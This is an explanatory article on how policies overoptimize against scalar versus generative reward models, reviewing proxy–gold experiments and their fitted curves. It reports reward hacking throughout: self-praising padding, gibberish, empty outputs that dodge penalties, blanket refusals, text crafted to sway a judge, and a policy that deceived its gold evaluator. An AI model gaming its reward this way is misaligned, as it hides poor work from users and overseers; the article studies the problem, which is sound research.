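# Controlled comparisons of overoptimization under generative and scalar reward models

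## What are scalar and generative reward models, and how is overoptimization measured?

A reward model, or judge, is a model that rates the responses of the language model being trained, called the policy, so that training can favour the better ones. Developers use judges for qualities that no program can check directly, such as whether an answer is helpful or a story is well written. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers collect a limited set of human preferences, train a judge on them, and use the judge for all later ratings.

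A judge fitted to limited data makes mistakes, and a policy that trains against it for long enough learns to exploit them. Typically, the policy's real quality rises with the judge's score at first, then falls while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

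Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on held-out examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training that an overoptimized policy does improve its score from the judge, even on held-out prompts, but that score no longer reflects what users want. Detecting overoptimization therefore requires a second measure of quality, not just new prompts.

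Gao and colleagues studied reward models that output a number. Many newer reward models output text, and some generate a page of reasoning before the verdict. The open question is whether switching to these models delays the peak or eliminates the decline.

### From a judge's scores to a trained policy

In each training step, the policy generates responses to some prompts, the judge rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rated responses more probable. Most recipes also limit the policy's drift by subtracting from the rating a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. KL divergence is zero when the distribution hasn't changed, and is measured here in nats.

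Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a judge, and it doesn't change any weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the judge picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization, but the compute required grows quickly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours.

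Early reinforcement learning work mostly used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes many small, bounded updates and trains an extra network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which doesn't need that extra network (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, textbook, 2025). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the update pushes the last response up by 1.41 units, pushes the first down by 1.41 and leaves the middle two alone. Scores of 5, 7, 7 and 9 would produce the same update, because GRPO uses only how the scores compare within the group.

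Online DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no scores, only preferences. The current policy generates two responses to a prompt, the judge names the better one, y⁺, and the worse one, y⁻, and training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the policy's probability for a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Minimizing the loss makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻, with both measured against the reference. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Offline DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO draws new pairs from the policy as it changes, so the judge evaluates the policy's recent responses.

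### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model modified to take a prompt x and a response y and return a single number, r(x, y). Coste and colleagues built theirs by replacing the layer that turns the network's internal state into word probabilities with a layer that has a single output.

Training data consist of pairs in which someone preferred one response to the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the preference to the two scores:

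P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss for a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Only the gap between scores enters the loss, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. Scalar scores therefore have no natural zero, and Gao and colleagues had to recentre each judge so that the untrained policy averaged 0.

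### Answer-only judges and reasoning judges

A generative judge keeps the ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) described the two main variants in *Generative Reward Models*. The first is an answer-only judge, which some papers call "non-reasoning". Its prompt contains the task and both responses, and it directly outputs a token for the winner. It is trained by plain next-token prediction on the correct token.

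In the second variant, called a reasoning judge or, in some papers, a "thinking" judge, the model generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict. Training it is less straightforward because preference data record which response won but not why. One approach is distillation, in which the judge learns to imitate the reasoning and verdicts of a stronger model. Another is to have the judge generate its own reasoning and train it on the chains that reached the right verdict. Mahan and colleagues also tried DPO, pairing chains that reached the right verdict with chains that reached the wrong one. Later work often trains the judge with GRPO, rewarding each correct verdict.

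An algorithm that needs a numerical reward can still use verdicts on pairs of responses. Mahan and colleagues compute the reward by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. If the judge gives probability p that a response beats a fixed reference response, the reward is log(p/(1 − p)). A p of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, and a p of 0.9 gives 2.2.

### Three choices inside "generative versus scalar"

The phrase "generative versus scalar" combines three design choices that can vary separately: whether the model uses a numerical head or generates text, whether it reasons, and whether it scores single responses or judges pairs. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) classifies reward models by two of these, the form of the reward and the scoring scheme. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar classification and adds a "semi-scalar" type, which generates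 both a written critique and a numerical score, so reasoning isn't limited to generative judges.

Generative and scalar reward models are similar when the generative judge does no reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, judges scored single responses from 0 to 9. Instead of the generated digit, the study used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, as the reward. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 therefore gives 7.5. Used this way, an answer-only judge turns a prompt and a response into one number in a single pass, as a scalar reward model does. The two still differ in their output layer, which is pretrained in the judge and new in the scalar model, and in their training target, which is a score for the judge and a preference for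 the scalar model. They might overoptimize alike, but the study did not include a scalar reward model to test this.

Judging responses in pairs instead of scoring them singly changes the reward signal and takes more computation. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues used pairwise judges and set each response's reward to its win rate against the other responses in its GRPO group. Eight responses need eight judgments when scored singly, but 28 when every pair is compared once. *RewardAnything* (2025) states the general rule that the number of judgments grows linearly with the number of responses for single scores and quadratically for pairs. Liu and colleagues report that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

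The other large 2026 study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used pairs of responses throughout. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies by online DPO on creative writing. Their judge rated each pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the first response, and they dropped pairs whose two ratings cancelled out.

| Study | Output of the judge | Reasoning first? | What the judge rates |
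|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | number from a head | no | single responses |
| Coste and colleagues | number from a head | no | single responses |
| Liu and colleagues | text | both kinds compared | single responses; pairs in a smaller experiment |
| Raychev and colleagues | text | both kinds compared | pairs |

The two older studies include no generative judge, and the two newer ones include no scalar reward model. Comparing an older result with a newer one changes the output head, scoring scheme, model family and task all at once.

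### The proxy–gold design

Finding the point where true quality peaks requires measuring it throughout training, and asking people thousands of times is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold evaluator, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. On those labels they trained smaller scalar reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The optimization never used the gold score, so any gap that opened between the two scores came from the proxy's errors.

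Coste and colleagues recreated the design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. In an earlier variant described by Lambert, Anthropic split real human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then trained the policy against one and scored it with both. This variant keeps human labels, but there is no reason to expect the second reward model to be more accurate than the first.

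Both 2026 studies apply the same setup to generative judges. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold evaluator and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its 0–9 scores. Raychev and colleagues made their own gold evaluator by training a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to stand in for preferences. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel a further set of story pairs and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

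The design can also be used to measure static agreement, which is how often a proxy matches the gold evaluator on a fixed set of responses. This requires no policy training, and most benchmarks for judges report something similar. But the fixed responses come from before optimization, while a peak depends on the judge's errors on responses that a policy produces after adapting to it.

In all of these experiments "quality" means whatever the gold evaluator scores highly, and a gold evaluator can be fooled as well.

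### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, KL can be calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n rather than measured. At n = 1,000, KL is 5.9 nats and d is 2.4. Increasing n sixtyfold, to 60,000, raises KL to only 10.0 nats and d to 3.2.

Two simple curves fitted the gold scores, with R standing for the gain over the initial policy:

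- for best-of-n, R(d) = d (a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on both the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, a is how effective optimization is at the start, and b is how quickly that effectiveness declines. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to responses drifting away from those the proxy was trained on, which makes its scores less and less reliable.

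The peaks follow by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which vanishes at

d = a/(2b)

and the gold gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b. It vanishes when ln d = a/b − 1, that is, at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b times d. Past the peak the best-of-n curve is back to zero gain at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance.

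An example with invented coefficients shows how sensitive the second formula is to b. Suppose one judge has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 under reinforcement learning. Then a/b = 3, and the gain peaks at 1.5 when d = e² = 7.4, a KL of about 55 nats. If a second judge has the same a but b = 0.15, then a/b = 4, and the gain peaks at 3.0 when d = e³ = 20.1, a KL of about 400 nats. Cutting b by a quarter nearly triples the distance to the peak and doubles its height. At d = 20.1, the first judge's policy has a gain of zero. In the best-of-n formula, the same change in b would move the peak only from d = 1.5 to d = 2.0.

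The exponential also makes the estimated peak sensitive to small errors in b. If the true b is 0.2 and the fitted value is off by up to 5%, the estimated peak can fall anywhere from 6.4 to 8.7. A peak observed during a run is therefore much better evidence than one extrapolated from a fitted curve.

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n curve fairly by settling on its form with data up to n = 1,000 before running n = 60,000, where it held. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but alternatives without this defect extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. They also warned that both curves might break down once policies could manipulate the judge. That warning deserves more weight with judges that take instructions in plain language, since a response can contain text addressed to the judge.

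### Training steps and KL divergence are different axes

The training step at which a run peaks depends on how fast the policy moves, as well as on the distance d at which the peak occurs. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, d, therefore grows roughly in proportion to steps, at some speed c, and a peak at distance d appears at step d/c. With the first invented judge, where the peak is at d = 7.4, a policy that moves 0.01 units per step peaks at step 740, and one that moves 0.02 units per step peaks at step 370. Plotted against steps, the first run looks twice as robust, even though both runs use the same judge.

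How fast the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the policy itself. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. The judge may also affect the speed, because contradictory verdicts pull the weights in opposite directions. A noisy judge could therefore delay the peak just by slowing the policy down.

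Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n sampling reached at most 8.4 nats, while PPO runs reached 150 and a few went further. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either judge's score.

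Plotting gold score against proxy score brings the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning closer together. This helps compare algorithms but not judges, because each judge scores on its own scale.

Liu and colleagues plot quality against training steps, for up to 1,200 steps, with no KL penalty by default. Raychev and colleagues follow policies for about 460 steps. Raychev and colleagues also show KL values for some runs, but warn readers not to derive a safe distance from them. The values come from old, smoothed exports, and some are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. A step also represents a different amount of training in each study: one used batches of 1,024 with eight responses per prompt, and the other used 192 prompts with two responses each. There is no sound way to say which study's peaks came earlier. The heights of peaks can be compared more safely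 than their positions, provided that the same gold evaluator scored both runs and each run continued past its peak.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

If the aim is to learn what the kind of judge does to the peak, everything else that can move the peak has to stay put:

- The base model from which the judges start. Both 2026 studies use Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba that can run with or without reasoning, and this is the part of the design they control best.
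- The judge's training data. Identical labels are not enough if one judge also gets to learn from the gold evaluator's reasoning, as the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues did.
- Judge size, which matters in its own right. Liu and colleagues tested answer-only judges up to 14 billion parameters but stopped at 8 billion for reasoning judges, because of cost.
- The policy, meaning the same starting weights and the same prompts. A policy that starts out better has less to gain.
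- The optimization algorithm and its settings, including any KL penalty. GRPO on averaged scores passes on how much better one response is, and online DPO passes on only which one won.
- The optimization budget. Runs should go past the peak and report KL as well as steps. Equal steps do not mean equal computing cost either: Liu and colleagues needed four extra machines, with eight GPUs each, just to host the reasoning judges.
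- The gold evaluator, which should be the same for every run and no closer kin to one judge than to another. Liu and colleagues avoided a Qwen3 gold evaluator for this reason. That of Raychev and colleagues is itself an answer-only Qwen3 judge, and they concede that this may favour the answer-only side.

Reward models also differ in their training objective. A scalar reward model learns from a Bradley-Terry loss and an answer-only judge from next-token prediction, and neither objective teaches a model to reason. Raychev and colleagues trained their answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning and their reasoning judges by GRPO, and they state that they compared two training pipelines and did not isolate the effect of reasoning. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for answer-only judges and distillation followed by GRPO for reasoning judges. In both studies, the two kinds of judge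 therefore differ in how they were trained as well as in how they answer.

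## What happens when a scalar reward model is replaced by a generative one?

A few experiments have trained policies against both kinds of reward model. In most of them, the policy trained against the generative model pads its answers less, and separate evaluators prefer its answers. But each experiment changed something besides the reward model's output, such as the training algorithm or the data the reward model learned from. Most also report results only for the finished policy, so they don't show when answer quality peaked during training.

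### Padding, gibberish and refusals

The sharpest contrast between scalar and generative reward models comes from creative writing. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, against a scalar reward model and, separately, against a reasoning judge. Given two responses, the judge writes criteria suited to the prompt, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each.

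In the scalar run, some responses soon became gibberish. Responses in that run averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of redundant explanation, meaning passages that praise the response or explain how well it meets the request. With the reasoning judge, responses averaged 1,292 in length, including 58 of redundant explanation. Redundant explanation accounts for 62% of the difference in length.

Jia and colleagues scored the policies in two ways, and the results conflict:

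| Starting model | Judge used in training | WritingBench | Eval RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | scalar | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | reasoning | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | scalar | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | reasoning | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy that had produced gibberish got the table's highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark of writing tasks. Jia and colleagues suspect that reward hacking inflated this score, so the evidence for the reasoning judge comes mostly from the last column.

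The gold evaluator, called the Eval RM, is also a scalar reward model. Jia and colleagues trained it on a preference dataset built from past responses to 211 user queries and human annotations of them, then used it to score the new policies on the same queries. They report that its scores correlate strongly with human judgments. Training on these queries should make its scores more accurate, although an optimized policy may write responses unlike any in the dataset. If the Eval RM shared the scalar judge's blind spots, it would overrate the policy trained with that judge, so shared blind spots can't explain why the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored higher.

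Human reviewers compared the two policies trained from the fine-tuned model on 166 test cases. They preferred the reasoning judge's policy in 28 cases and the scalar judge's in 18, and saw no difference in 120. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The gap between the policies' Eval RM scores is smaller when training starts from the fine-tuned model (0.24) than when it starts from the base model (1.01).

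The two runs differed in much more than the judge's output. The scalar model learned from about 200,000 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. The reasoning judge learned from sample critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 10,000 writing pairs, which Jia and colleagues selected with the help of a scalar reward model. The scalar model rated single responses, and GRPO trained the policy on its scores. The reasoning judge compared pairs, and a new algorithm, BRPO (bootstrapped relative policy optimization), trained its policy. BRPO picks a random response from each prompt's group of responses as a reference, then gives +1 to every response that beats it and −1 to the rest. In a group of 16, it discards the prompt if 13 or more verdicts are the same.

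BRPO could reduce reward hacking with either type of reward model. Under GRPO, the strength of an update depends on how far a response's score is from the others. If 15 responses tie and the sixteenth scores much higher, its advantage (the amount by which the update pushes it up) is 3.9. Under BRPO, no advantage exceeds 1, so GRPO can reinforce a trick that fools the reward model almost four times as strongly. The comparison doesn't include a run of BRPO with the scalar model, in which a response would count as a winner if it outscored the reference. Such a run would separate the effect of BRPO from that of the generative model.

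The reasoning judge was the better choice, but selecting a judge by static agreement would have favored the scalar model. On 1,036 pairs of creative writing, the scalar model agreed with the recorded preference 64.7% of the time and the reasoning judge 57.5%. Jia and colleagues had to stop training the reasoning judge early because, by the later stages, their sampling filter was discarding over 95% of the data. With better training, the reasoning judge might have outperformed the scalar model by more.

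Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, kept the algorithm fixed. They trained the judge on ordinary preference pairs to rewrite a rejected response as the preferred one and to copy a preferred response unchanged, so it outputs a response rather than a verdict. Their method then compares the policy's response with the judge's output and gives each token +1 until the two first diverge. After that, a token gets −1 if the judge would have generated a different token at that point and 0 if it would have generated the same one.

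Zhou and colleagues used PPO to train 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter policies with either a scalar reward model, the new rewards delivered token by token, or the new rewards summed into one number per response. The summed version is the useful one for comparing reward models because it gives the policy a single number per response, as a scalar model does. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the summed rewards won 67% to 79% of comparisons against those trained with the scalar model, depending on the task and policy.

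The summed version also avoided a length bias. In the dialogue-summary data, the preferred summary was the longer one 61% of the time. The scalar reward model learned this pattern, and the 2-billion-parameter policy's summaries grew from an average length of 147 to 162. With the summed rewards, they stayed at 145.

Refusals were harder to fix. When the training data reward safety, a policy can score well by declining to answer anything. Zhou and colleagues measured the loss of helpfulness with a separate reward model. The smaller policy's helpfulness score started at −3.5 and fell to −9.6 with the scalar model and −9.2 with the summed rewards, but only to −4.1 with token-by-token rewards. For this policy, changing the reward model did almost nothing about refusals, and nearly all the improvement came from rewarding each token. For the larger policy, the summed rewards prevented part of the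 loss, with a score of −8.2 compared with −12.2 for the scalar model.

Policies can also exploit a reward built from generated text. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive rewards and kept the penalties, the smaller policy learned to output nothing 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86%, since an empty response contains no tokens to penalize. All these results describe finished policies, so they show which kinds of hacking occurred but not when it began.

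### The same preference labels for both judges

A comparison from Northeastern University in China holds more variables fixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, started both the generative and scalar judges from the same Llama models, with 3 or 8 billion parameters. They trained both judges on the same 40,500 human preference labels and used each to train the same policies with GRPO. The generative judge had one advantage because it also learned from the annotators' written reasons, while the scalar judge saw only which response they preferred.

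The generative judge was much better than the scalar model at ranking fixed pairs of responses, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two were used to train policies. In Writing-Zero, training with the less accurate judge produced the better policy. Neither result supports choosing a judge by how well it ranks fixed pairs.

Wang and colleagues first used the generative judge in a standard way, in which it compares each new response with a reference response from the current policy. The reward is the probability the judge gives to the token that names the new response as better. They also tried an answer-only version and a method of their own that ranks responses. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. GPT-5 compared each policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The policies in these runs reasoned before answering.

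| Judge and form of reward | 3B judge, Llama policy | 8B judge, Llama policy | 3B judge, Qwen2.5 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% | 27.8% |
| Answer-only, token probability | 32.4% | 35.1% | 28.4% |
| Reasoning, token probability | 31.4% | 35.8% | 30.9% |
| Reasoning, ranked against fixed answers | 35.8% | 39.4% | 34.5% |
| Same, with eight votes per comparison | 37.5% | 41.3% | 35.8% |

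The first two rows come closest to isolating the change of output head, though the scalar model rated each response alone while the answer-only judge compared it with a reference. The answer-only judge's win rate was 1.9 points higher with the Llama policy and 0.6 points higher with the Qwen2.5 policy. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points, so these differences could be noise. On the four other benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 policy trained with the answer-only judge did no better than the one trained with the scalar model.

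The full gap between the scalar model and the best method is more convincing, at 8.1 points with 8-billion-parameter judges. Only 2.6 points came from switching to a reasoning judge, and the other 5.5 came from ranking and voting. The best method took 11.8 hours of training, compared with 8.2 for the scalar model.

These numbers don't show whether quality declined. Wang and colleagues saved each policy every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on 500 validation prompts, so a run that collapsed after its best checkpoint would look the same as one that stayed level. The comparison is close to one of peak quality, provided that the runs lasted long enough to reach their peaks.

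### How finely a judge can grade

Wang and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to how verdicts are converted into scores. The conversion matters because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group of responses, and some judges' scores are too coarse to show any.

Suppose a scalar reward model gives four responses scores of 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 and 4.04. The mean is 4.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Now suppose a generative judge scores the responses in whole numbers from 0 to 9 and gives all four a 9. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

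The judge may still have given the higher score a greater probability for some of the four responses than for others. The expected score, the probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used as their reward, reflects these differences. If the judge gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the four responses, and gives 8 the remainder, the expected scores are 8.6, 8.7, 8.8 and 8.9. GRPO turns these into the same four advantages as before.

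Finer scores aren't always safer, because GRPO amplifies a meaningless gap of 0.01 as readily as a real one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this as one cause of reward hacking in image generators, where the model overfits to negligible differences that group normalization magnifies. A scalar head almost never gives two responses the same score, so its scores keep changing the policy even when the differences between them are meaningless. A judge that outputs whole numbers provides less signal as the responses in more groups all tie at the top score. Training then slows, which could by itself delay the peak.

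Expected scores work less well for reasoning judges. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning judge to rate single responses and recorded the probability of its positive verdict. That probability was below 0.1 for 42.3% of responses, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for only 11.7%. The judge's reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge outputs it. Any remaining uncertainty appears as different verdicts from different chains of reasoning, so measuring it requires running the judge several times.

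Repeated runs did not solve the problem in Wang and colleagues' test. With 3-billion-parameter judges, averaging the token probabilities over several chains gave a win rate of 30.1%, a majority vote gave 32.8%, and ranking every response against the others gave 36.4% with the same number of judge calls. The averages used the probability of a single preference token. The experiment did not test an expected score over ten levels, which might do better.

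*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recovers gradations in the reward from the length of the judge's reasoning. When the judge gives a plain verdict on a pair, the method divides the reward by the number of tokens written before the verdict, assuming that long reasoning indicates a close call. A verdict after 500 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one after 2,000.

### Does ranking raise the ceiling?

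Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) has two versions. In the first, the judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and a response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. In the second, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that a reference policy generated before training. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors the response beats.

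Wang and colleagues write that their theory suggests ranking allows "a higher attainable performance ceiling" than scalar rewards. If this meant that quality peaks higher before a policy starts to exploit the judge, it would be a claim about overoptimization. The proofs don't address that. They contain no model of a judge's errors, and they never compare the best quality attainable under the two kinds of reward. What they establish is narrower:

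- If a reward is a linear function of true quality with a positive slope, GRPO computes the same advantages from the reward as it would from true quality. This describes an ideal reward, and a scalar head could satisfy it as well as a ranking could.
- When a judge's verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), a known voting rule finds the consistent ranking that agrees with as many votes as possible.
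- Anchors from a fixed policy keep the reward for a given response from changing as the policy improves, whereas anchors from the current policy would not. An ordinary scalar reward model that stays frozen during training has this property already.

The first result exposes a weakness of ranking. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The ideal advantages are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. A judge that always ranks them correctly awards 0, 1, 2 and 3 wins, which GRPO converts to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The third response is below average, but ranking gives it a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues reply that a much better response beats more competitors, so win counts reflect margins. This is true when the competitors are spread out in quality or the verdicts are noisy. With consistent verdicts within one group, the counts depend only on the order.

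Ranking might still delay overoptimization for a different reason. Like BRPO, it limits the reward from a single unusually high score. The anchor version also loses its training signal once every response beats every anchor, which would slow further optimization. Testing either idea requires a plot of gold quality over the course of training, but RRC measures only the selected checkpoints, and its claim and evidence concern final performance.

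### A scalar head trained alongside text generation

The clearest evidence on overoptimization in this group comes from a scalar reward model. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the scalar head and changed how the model behind it was trained. They call the result a generalizable reward model, or GRM, but Wang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for generative reward models.

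The design responds to a problem with new output layers. A scalar head starts with random weights, and training it sends large, arbitrary corrections back into the language model. These can damage features that the model acquired in pretraining and that would help it judge unfamiliar responses. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the original text output layer next to the scalar head and train both:

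L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. In the version that worked best, L_text falls as the model assigns more probability to the preferred response. The constant α sets the balance between the two losses. The judge uses only the scalar head to score responses.

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data. It raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 pairs from 72.1% to 73.2% on pairs like those in training, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A policy under optimization also produces unfamiliar responses, so Yang and colleagues then tested the reward models in the proxy–gold design. They used a 7-billion-parameter scalar model as the gold evaluator and trained the proxies on 20,000 pairs that it had labelled.

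Yang and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, a KL divergence of 5 nats. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score under the ordinary scalar model gained only 0.5 and stopped improving after about 4 nats, or 150 samples, while the proxy score kept rising. With the text loss, the gold score gained 1.5 and both scores rose throughout. The difference was starker with PPO, where gold scores fell from early in training under the ordinary scalar model but rose along with the proxy score under the model with the text loss. When Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the gold score with the text loss still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. Ensembles of three scalar models, the remedy Coste and colleagues proposed, helped less.

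These experiments reach only moderate optimization, so a decline could begin later. Best-of-n went to half the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached, and the PPO runs made a single pass over 20,000 prompts. The gold evaluator also comes from the same Mistral family as the larger proxies, although the ordinary scalar models had that advantage too.

Within this range, the comparison is unusually well controlled, because only the training loss changed while the head, labels, scoring scheme and algorithm stayed the same. In slides on the work, Yang and colleagues place their model between scalar and generative reward models. A generative judge keeps its pretrained output layer and trains on text, so it may get much the same protection without an added loss. If so, part of the advantage that other studies attribute to written verdicts or reasoning would come from leaving the pretrained features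 intact. A policy trained against an answer-only judge should then overoptimize about as slowly as one trained against the model with the text loss, but none of these studies tested that prediction.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons both changes only the output head and tracks gold quality through training. Three other projects use generative judges at scale, but they don't do both either.

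Hong and colleagues report that their reasoning judge trains better policies than a scalar reward model. They used the scalar model in a standard pipeline that scores single responses and the reasoning judge in a new one that compares pairs, so the comparison changed both the reward model and the pipeline.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used both kinds of reward model, for different purposes, in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For tasks without a known answer, a scalar reward model picks the best of several candidate responses. A generative reward model then compares the policy's response with that choice, and the reward comes from that comparison. Programs that check answers handle some of the other tasks.

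In the researchers' first large run with a generative judge, test scores still peaked at around 3,500 steps and then gradually fell, even though the run drew on millions of new prompts. The judge rated the policy's response above the reference on about 90% of those prompts. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference, and that hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores. Without a matching run on scalar rewards, we can't tell whether the generative judge delayed the peak.

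*RewardDance* (2025) applies generative judges of up to 26 billion parameters to image and video generation. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a new image beats a reference. The paper claims that its large judges resist hacking, citing rewards that stay varied late in training instead of converging on one high value. Varied rewards suggest that the policy hasn't collapsed into a single kind of output, but they don't rule out hacking, because they are the judge's own scores and a policy could exploit the judge in many ways at once.

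A direct test looks feasible. Two judges would start from the same base model and rate one response at a time. One would get a new scalar head, while the other would keep its text output layer and, without reasoning first, give its expected score over the digits 0 to 9. Both can be trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same preference pairs, because the loss needs only a number for each response. Training the same policy against each judge until well past the peak in gold score, as measured by a separate evaluator, would then isolate the effect of the output head.

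## Do reasoning judges prevent the decline that answer-only judges produce?

In the study from Meta and Yale by Liu and colleagues, some reasoning judges prevented the decline, at least by the gold evaluator's scores. Gold scores peaked and then collapsed for all the policies trained against answer-only judges, but kept improving for policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters. However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the strongest of these policies, they found that it earned its scores by deceiving the gold evaluator.

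### The experiment

The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, scored roughly 164,000 examples from 0 to 9, writing out its reasoning before each score. Qwen3 models then learned to predict those scores. The answer-only judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching its scores. After training, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote 982 tokens on average before each score.

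The judge prompt places the policy's response between two markers. It instructs the judge to consider, above all, whether the response carries out the user's instruction precisely, and to penalize anything the user didn't ask for. Because policies had tried to manipulate the judge in preliminary runs, the prompt used in the main runs also tells the judge to check for text crafted to win a high score and to treat any response containing it as very poor.

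Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the gold evaluator each scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The choice of prompts can't explain a large drop in the average score, because scores between 0 and 9 have a standard deviation of at most 4.5, which makes the standard error of the average at most 0.14 points. Scores could vary more between repeated training runs.

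### Answer-only judges: a peak and a collapse

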